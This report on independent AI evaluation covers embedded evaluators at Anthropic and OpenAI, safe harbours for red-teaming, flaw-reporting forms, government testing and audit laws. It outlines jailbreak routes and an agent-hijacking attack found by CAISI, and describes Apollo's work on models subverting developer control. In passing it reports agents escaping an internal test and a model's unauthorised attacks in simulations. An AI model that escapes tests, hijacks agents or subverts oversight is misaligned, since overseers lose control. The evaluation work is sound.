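Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Accenture, Anthropic's other partner, also has more limited access than METR.

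OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later, on 16 November. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate assignment:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
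- Transluce, a research lab that studies AI models, will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will analyse models during training and help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six METR staff with employee-like access; SecureBio and Accenture with less | Six Apollo staff, plus teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
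| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo; METR's first assessment covers one training run |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, data, records and monitoring systems, according to the assignment |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR | Apollo and Transluce can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
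| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |

Neither company fully meets the Forum's fifth condition. Anthropic comes much closer, but it keeps its model architecture off limits, which the Forum's exceptions would not allow. This restriction may make little difference to most of METR's work. It could matter more if a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder for people to read, since evaluators would want to know about such a change early.

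OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, though some give extensive access. METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different points in the training run, read records of what the model did, and examine the warnings that monitoring produced. Testers of the finished model never get this evidence. METR will set its own priorities within that run.

Apollo's assignment is built around the claims that training did not reward OpenAI's models for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. These four claims give evaluators something definite to refute. They also depend on each other. For example, finding no record of attempted subversion is reassuring only if an attempt would have left a trace.

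Access like METR's at Anthropic doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. The published version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic had it removed.

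### OpenAI's terms and its pledge

Critics said OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read internal Slack messages, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment that several AI companies signed in September, without mentioning the earlier promise.

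The restriction on staff contact is probably the most damaging. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This would give employees good reason to keep quiet about worries that management hasn't heard or has dismissed. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The Hugging Face inquiry supports her, since its investigators needed staff to explain how OpenAI had built the data.

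OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors had a way to get formal statements about things they learned informally, and could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

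The reply about standards is only partly convincing. No settled standard existed in November, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed. By then Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR, which shows that a developer could accept them.

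OpenAI's better defence is that this is a first phase. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year before it offered employee-like access, and a company may reasonably want to build trust first. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and a team that can speak only to approved colleagues doesn't have it. If this is a first phase, the next agreements should lift the restrictions on staff contact.

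### Whose questions the evaluators answer

Even with wider access, embedding might let developers decide what evaluation is for. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that frontier companies already largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. They fear that if evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, independent evaluation will serve a narrow, developer-centred purpose. They want it also to serve the public and the organisations that use AI, and to judge a system in the setting where it is used. For instance, a model may need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

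Embedded evaluators would tell an employer little about whether to trust a hiring tool, but that is a separate question the employer can investigate elsewhere. The Forum's signatories describe embedding as a complement to other kinds of oversight. A focus on what happens inside a developer can also serve people outside it. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test but suffered a break-in because of it, so outsiders have a direct interest in how the company runs such tests. Competition for skilled evaluators is a more practical worry, because anyone who spends a year inside a frontier company is unavailable for other work.

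Kalkar and colleagues have a stronger argument about who sets the terms. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it is closer to hired help than to independent scrutiny. METR can choose its own priorities at OpenAI only within a training run that OpenAI selected. Its position at Anthropic is stronger, because it can assess the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto over its findings. Evaluators' independence depends on whether they can choose the question, follow up unexpected findings and report them to someone outside the company. They can do all of this while working in the company's offices, if the agreement allows it.

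The agreement can't settle what happens if the company loses interest. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, so a company could avoid an embarrassing report. Kalkar and colleagues' objection is therefore much stronger against voluntary arrangements than against putting evaluators inside the company.

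## The case for open evaluation by anyone

An evaluator that works by invitation, as METR does inside Anthropic, can lose its access. Supporters of open evaluation want some testing to go ahead whether or not the developer welcomes it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They want companies to stop discouraging people who test released models in good faith, and they want this testing to supplement the tests run by developers and invited outsiders.

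### What uninvited testers add

A developer's staff can't anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of users will try. Outside researchers have got past the safeguards of released models by writing in languages with little training text, by using persuasion techniques, and by fine-tuning a model through the developer's own interface until it stopped refusing. These findings don't directly show how dangerous a model's abilities are, but they matter to the decision to release it, because a developer that sells a model it rates High in biology is relying on the safeguards to work.

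Supporters also argue that public methods are easier to criticise. Longpre and colleagues complain that outsiders mostly can't reproduce the results companies report from internal attacks on their own models. Anyone can check the tasks and scoring of a public test, but not those of a test that OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI could suggest a fix for SEC-bench Pro's grading software because that test is public.

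The remaining argument is that open evaluation gives companies one less way to retaliate against testers. Companies run programmes that give selected researchers extra access or free credits, but applicants may never hear back, and many researchers believe that it helps to know someone at the company. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers without connections to the leading companies often fear losing their accounts, and perhaps a future job. If testers don't need a company's permission, it can't punish them by withdrawing it. But they still need an account to test a closed model, and the company can close that account.

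### Terms of service and account bans

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and the terms of service let the company sue people who break the policy or close their accounts. A researcher who tests a model by trying to get bomb-making instructions from it breaks the same rule as someone who wants to build a bomb.

Longpre and colleagues know of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Suspended users get no refund, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses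 made it hard to open new accounts.

Lawsuits are a more distant threat. Researchers worry most about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows civil claims over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies have used such laws against people who study ordinary software security. The paper's nearest example in AI is OpenAI's claim, made while defending itself against a copyright suit, that the New York Times had hacked its model by probing it.

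It is hard to tell how much research these rules have prevented. The paper bases its account of their effects on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, and acknowledges that this leaves out anyone who gave up or never started. It establishes that companies have banned researchers, but not how often, and the best-documented case concerns copyright. The authors also observed that some researchers choose milder subjects or share their findings only with personal contacts. If that is common, it probably affects dangerous-capability evaluations more than most research, because they require the most alarming prompts.

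### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow agreed rules. Many software companies already make this promise to security researchers who report flaws privately, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research.

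The paper published with the letter proposes two commitments for companies. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue a researcher who tests only the permitted systems, avoids harming users, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. It could not be the sole judge of whether the researcher acted in good faith, so the researcher could defend the work in court. The safe harbour would protect researchers only from civil claims. Some tests, such as asking an image generator for illegal pictures, may be crimes, and only governments can protect researchers from prosecution.

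The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A company could let universities and nonprofits vet researchers and issue them access keys. The company could trace each key to the institution that issued it, and the institution would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan's role as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data is a precedent. A company unwilling to share control over access could instead set up a transparent appeals process and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

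One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later review of a person's conduct, so malicious users would gain nothing. This seems right for the legal promise, since terms of service are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. It is less convincing for account bans. A researcher asking for help with a pathogen looks much like an attacker, and the attacker may have the answer before an appeal tells them apart. Vetting testers in advance is safer for the most dangerous subjects, but they would then still need permission, from a university instead of the developer. Longpre and colleagues also accept that a company might choose only a few partner institutions and leave out its critics.

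Even a complete safe harbour would not give testers a helpful-only model, so they would still have to get past the safeguards before measuring what the model can do.

### Who offers protection in 2026

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In July 2024, OpenAI promised on its bug bounty page to protect "model issues research" that followed its policy. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators to make the industry more transparent.

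In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes through which outsiders report security flaws, published standard wording that any of its clients can adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared standard for testing AI systems in good faith. The standard covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and other probing of its behaviour. HackerOne sides with researchers on who decides what counts as good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to established practice. The company also can't withdraw the safe harbour's protection retroactively.

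Each company has to opt in, however, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default. Adopting the AI version also doesn't extend a programme to any new systems. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the AI version is needed because the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

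Anthropic's published terms offer much less than the letter asked for. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for conventional security holes. The policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of the company's models, and Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but the policy doesn't clearly protect the people who find them. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne. The programme's record at that point showed a safe harbour for security research, but the entry for an AI safe harbour was blank. Anthropic directed researchers to its bug bounty, which may have different terms. It also has a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's safeguards on any question.

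OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It accepts reports of several kinds of abuse, including attacks that hijack a user's AI agent with planted text, provided these work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for jailbreaks involving particular harms, including biological risks. Researchers must apply to join the biology programme and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

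Researchers who want to test for dangerous capabilities without applying first therefore have no clear assurance from either company. OpenAI's 2024 promise comes closest, if it still stands. OpenAI's biology programme may well find serious flaws, but it isn't open evaluation, because the company chooses the testers and the agreement they sign probably restricts what they can publish.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

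Someone who finds a flaw also has to find the right people to tell. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and Anthropic asks researchers who discover such a flaw to send each company a separate report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Google's bounty program accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines and directs content violations elsewhere. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

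They built a common form, also called FLARE-AI, to solve this. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Such material can be illegal even to possess, and the form redirects these reports to the proper authorities. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. It stores nothing by default, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

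The team behind the FLARE-AI reporting form consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several recipients of reports have committed to connecting their systems to it. In trials, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. A public demonstration version was available by June 2026, but the team had not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also can't make a developer act on a report. Testers could use it to report dangerous capabilities, since it accepts reports of any hazard, but these may take longer to fix than a faulty filter because a company can't easily remove a model's knowledge of, for example, virology.

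### Shared tools

Open evaluation also needs software, tasks and money. The UK's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. Testers use it to combine a set of tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them and a way of scoring the answers. They can then run the same test on many models. Inspect also logs each attempt, so others can look for mistakes that don't show in the final score, like the one in OpenAI's protein-binding test.

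Public task sets let people with no connection to a developer run the same test, though the tasks can end up in a model's training data. Independent leaderboards are useful when one operator runs every model under the same conditions. Otherwise the ranking may partly reflect who built the best harness. A common format for results would also make scores easier to compare, if it recorded the harness, the number of attempts and the token limit along with the score.

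Computing credits are the least developed part of the proposal. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that shares computing resources with researchers, distributes credits that AI developers contribute. Longpre and colleagues would also like it to help choose the institutions that vet researchers. But even if a public body distributes the credits, researchers would still depend on the companies they are testing to provide them. Public or charitable funding would be better.

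### Hard cases

Open evaluation can't directly cover models that the public can't use yet. The safe harbour proposal covers only released models, so it would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Open evaluation could help indirectly, because one group can write a test and another can run it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that outsiders can develop some evaluations without access to the model. A university group could publish a test, and the developer or an embedded evaluator could run it on an unreleased model. This wouldn't work for every test, since some elicitation methods have to be adjusted repeatedly to a particular model. The public would also have to trust whoever ran the test to report the result.

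Some tasks are too hazardous to share, and for some weapons risks the best tests may need classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues think people can exaggerate this problem in biology, where much of test development needs no security clearance. SecureBio's virology questions, for example, measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods without mentioning a dangerous pathogen. But a stronger test would get closer to the dangerous work itself, and few people would want it available to anyone who asked.

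Cost is a more ordinary problem, but it may exclude more people. Long agent tests need large token budgets, and a group that could afford only a small one would underestimate what the model can do, as the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks showed. Open evaluation is therefore best suited to cheap tests that many people can repeat with variations, such as attempts to break safeguards. Grants and credits could pay for some long agent tests, but probably not enough for a company to rely on the results.

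Opening a programme to everyone also brings in many bad reports. Anthropic warned in its old disclosure programme that it would close false or merely theoretical reports produced by automated scanners or AI. Thurnherr and colleagues list weaker quality control among the disadvantages of leaving outsiders to develop evaluations independently, and suggest that governments could accredit evaluators. Accreditation would help buyers and regulators decide whom to trust, but if companies admitted only accredited testers, evaluation would no longer be open to anyone.

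Supporters can reply that when testers publish their methods, others can find bad work, and this is mostly true of false alarms. If someone claims that a model gives usable instructions for an attack, others can repeat the prompts and ask an expert to judge the answers. False reassurance is much harder to detect. A tester who finds nothing may have used a weak harness, stopped too early or run into refusals, and another amateur who repeats the test will probably get the same result. Open evaluation can therefore show that a model is more dangerous than its developer claimed, but it provides only weak evidence that a model is safe.

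### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models come closest to what supporters of open evaluation want, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Longpre and colleagues found that in early 2024 much of the independent research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could test them on their own computers without risking an account ban. Researchers can also examine an open-weight model's internals and train away its refusals. They can keep a fixed copy, whereas a company can change or retire a closed model before anyone has confirmed a finding.

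Testers can face legal restrictions even when they can download a model. Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property, and Meta kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. But in practice, a company would struggle to stop someone who already had a copy.

Researchers who choose open-weight models would often prefer to test the systems that millions of people use, where a flaw poses an immediate risk, but those systems rarely allow equally deep access. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so an attack developed on an open-weight model may also reveal a weakness in a closed one. Capability measurements carry over less well, and a result for an open-weight model is poor evidence about a more capable closed model.

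Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for outsiders to test, but it also makes a dangerous capability more serious if it is discovered after release. If an outsider finds that a closed model can help with a biological attack, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that people who develop misuse tests for an open-weight model need the same access its future misusers will have, including the ability to train it further. This work has to happen before release to inform the decision whether to publish the weights, and at that stage only the developer can grant the access.

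## The case for government testing and compulsory audits

A law can require developers to grant the access that they now give METR and the government institutes voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. A company is most likely to withhold access when a test threatens a launch it badly needs.

Some advocates of state involvement want government laboratories to run the tests. Others want governments to license private auditors and require developers to hire them.

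### What a government can add

Compulsory scrutiny would also protect careful companies from careless rivals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside scrutiny always costs something. If only some developers accept it, their competitors avoid that cost, and the public is still exposed to the least careful company.

Governments and insurers could get many developers to take part in audits without a legal duty. Governments could insist on audits when they buy models, and insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited ones. But a buyer's influence is mostly limited to the product it is buying, so it has little control over what a developer does with its unreleased models.

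In other industries, legislators often acted only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders campaigned for the federal law of 1926. They thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety rules.

The other argument for state testing is that governments can draw on secret information. The AI Security Institute says that working out how an attack would unfold and who might attempt it often requires highly sensitive information. For example, a test of whether a model would help a hostile state's hackers is more useful if the testers know what those hackers can already do. Intelligence agencies may know this, but they are unlikely to share it with a nonprofit evaluator.

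This argument applies to only some of the tests, as SecureBio's virology questions show. It favors government testers, or private ones with security clearance, and does little to support a general duty to hire an auditor.

### What the government institutes do by agreement

The UK institute focuses on the misuse of models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, what models can do autonomously, their effects on society, and the strength of their safeguards. In 2024, it described a plan to test in tiers, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If these show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend longer on elicitation and try new attacks by hand. If they find further surprises, the model gets full testing by outside or in-house experts, and sometimes a human uplift study. This saves scarce experts for the models that most need them, but it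 works only if the automated tests don't miss a dangerous model, which the institute called an open scientific question.

The AI Security Institute has no power to stop a model's release. According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, the institute is not a regulator and regards its tests as early warnings. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute's staff said that they never endorse a model as safe.

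Even so, voluntary testing has led to repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI's team had early access to the product, which helped it understand the design, and later attacked the released version. It found two unknown security holes that at first looked useless because other protections blocked an attacker from using them. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

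This was a flaw in a product's security rather than a dangerous ability of the model. The UK institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is more relevant. From May 2025, its team looked for universal jailbreaks in prototypes of the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, shared the reasoning of its monitoring models, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again.

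The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some described settings that let malicious content pass without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected those settings. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so the institute thought OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker and close their account.

OpenAI wrote this account and had reason to choose cases that went well. But the institutes had deep access and OpenAI made repairs quickly, and a legal duty would probably not have improved either. A voluntary partner can also publish unwelcome results, as the AI Security Institute did in September 2026 when it reported Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. However, neither institute could have ordered OpenAI to fix anything, and the case for a law depends on what happens when a company refuses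 access or rejects a finding.

### Frontier AI audits and their levels of assurance

Many supporters of compulsory testing and audits would rather have private auditors do most of the work, under government supervision. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit may include tests for dangerous capabilities, but it also covers matters such as how the company protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model.

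Advocates of auditing the whole company argue that a correct finding about one model can mislead. The developer may be using a riskier version internally, or may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and the developer may protect its public product well but its model weights poorly.

Audits also differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

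| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless practice; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
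| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level, AAL-1, was achievable immediately. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought it might eventually be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

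How much assurance an audit provides depends on its level. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so a compulsory audit at that level would catch mistakes but probably not deliberate deception.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they are small for the companies concerned. The most expensive AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.12% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, which is the threshold in Illinois's new law.

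Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to adapt to new models. They also don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, as they do in financial auditing. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of this auditing. The UK institute partly counters the claim that governments struggle to recruit, since it built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams within about a year, though few other governments have managed this.

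### What a licensed verifier should decide

A licensed auditor of this kind is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). It checks whether an AI system meets criteria set by someone else. Kalkar and colleagues want to keep its role narrow and treat its findings as evidence for others to act on.

An independent verification organization (IVO) should decide whether a specific version of a system meets the stated requirements under stated conditions, and identify the limits of that finding. It should also be free to conclude that it has too little evidence, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Each new version would need a new review.

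Lawmakers, not the IVO, should decide which risks deserve regulation. Regulators and courts should decide whether a product may be sold and what penalty a company deserves, while buyers and insurers can draw their own conclusions. In a biology test, for example, the IVO could report that a model scored above a set threshold with its filters on, but it would not choose the threshold or block the release.

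An independent verification organisation (IVO) should not certify its own competence or methods. A separate body would license IVOs, inspect samples of their work and withdraw licences from those that perform badly. Kalkar and colleagues think this body should never run evaluations itself, because that would give it a conflict of interest. They would also stop companies from choosing their own IVO.

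Kalkar and colleagues want findings to apply to a particular service or decision process, such as an AI tutor in a classroom, while Brundage and colleagues want conclusions about the developer as a whole. The narrower rule is better for everyday uses, but for dangerous capabilities it is usually better to assess the whole company. A review limited to a customer's service would not have covered the internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

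### Duties to be audited and registers of auditors

Some AI auditing laws require developers to undergo an audit, while others only set out who may call themselves an auditor. A state that has only the second kind of law can register many qualified auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

California has taken the second course. SB 813, which it enacted in September 2026, lets organisations become designated IVOs if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Kalkar and colleagues note that SB 813 doesn't require developers to obtain an evaluation.

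Of the three states with similar frontier AI laws (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside test of the model itself. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree, under Appendix 3.5, to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

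The White House Accord of September 2026 legally requires less of companies. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation.

| Rule | Duty | Tester | Frequency | Start date | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories have outsiders test models with systemic risks, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | As part of a model's risk assessment | AI Act duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
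| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers undergo an audit of compliance | A competent, financially independent third party | Every year | January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state designates IVOs | Organisations that earn the designation | No required evaluations | Designation by 2028 | None for developers that go without an evaluation |
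| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state | Registered auditors | No required audits | Registration by 2029 | None for developers that go without an audit |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Very large frontier developers undergo checks on how they mitigate catastrophic risks | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | Every six months | Not yet law | None unless it becomes law |
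| White House Accord | Companies pledge internal controls and outside auditing | External auditors | No legally binding interval | Signed September 2026 | None |

Other American proposals offer incentives instead of imposing duties. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass a check can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for IVOs, which the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

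A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the IVOs that audit frontier models twice a year. CAISI also tests models, and if it continued, it would be in the position that Kalkar and colleagues warn against. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so whatever Congress agreed on could replace the duties in Illinois.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

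Illinois's law is the clearest American example of a duty to be audited, but the audit does not test the model. The details here come from the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor signed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must write a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it is that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

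The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, including its own framework, and describes any material departures from them. But the developer sets the thresholds in that framework. If it set them too high, it could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

The audit could still catch a developer that promised a test and then skipped it. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company must publish and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to enforce them. Developers also report on risks from internal use of their models, usually every three months.

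Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the January 2028 starting date for companies that qualify by then. The largest penalty, $3 million, is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, which might worry more about a public finding against it.

### Objections to compulsion

A law requiring audits can create demand for auditors faster than anyone can train them. Kalkar and colleagues concede that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, and that no criteria or institutions yet exist for certifying evaluators. If companies must hire an auditor by a deadline, some will hire weak ones.

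This objection is manageable for the Illinois audits. The thresholds should limit the duty to a few companies, which have until 2028 to prepare, and several specialist organisations can share an audit if one of them takes responsibility for it. The shortage would be much worse if governments also required IVOs to check the AI tools that schools and employers use, which Kalkar and colleagues hope will eventually happen for high-risk uses.

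Capture is harder to prevent. Auditors and developers often know each other socially and share ideas about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Companies can also influence the law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found that a catastrophe was imminent.

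Politicians can capture a testing body too, by cutting its budget or replacing its leaders. Kalkar and colleagues reply that lawmakers should separate the people who write the rules from those who apply them, and have another body supervise the auditors. The supervisor could be a nonprofit outside the government, as it is for American engineering degrees. This would help, but most of these bodies don't exist yet, and the field is so small that the same people might run several of them.

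Audits can also become mere paperwork. Financial auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the profession still tends to put procedure ahead of larger problems. Illinois runs this risk because its auditors check compliance. One remedy is to have auditors attack systems as security testers do, instead of only checking documents against a list. A regulator could also slip simulated cases into AI auditors' routine work to see whether they notice the problem, as supervisors can do in forensic laboratories.

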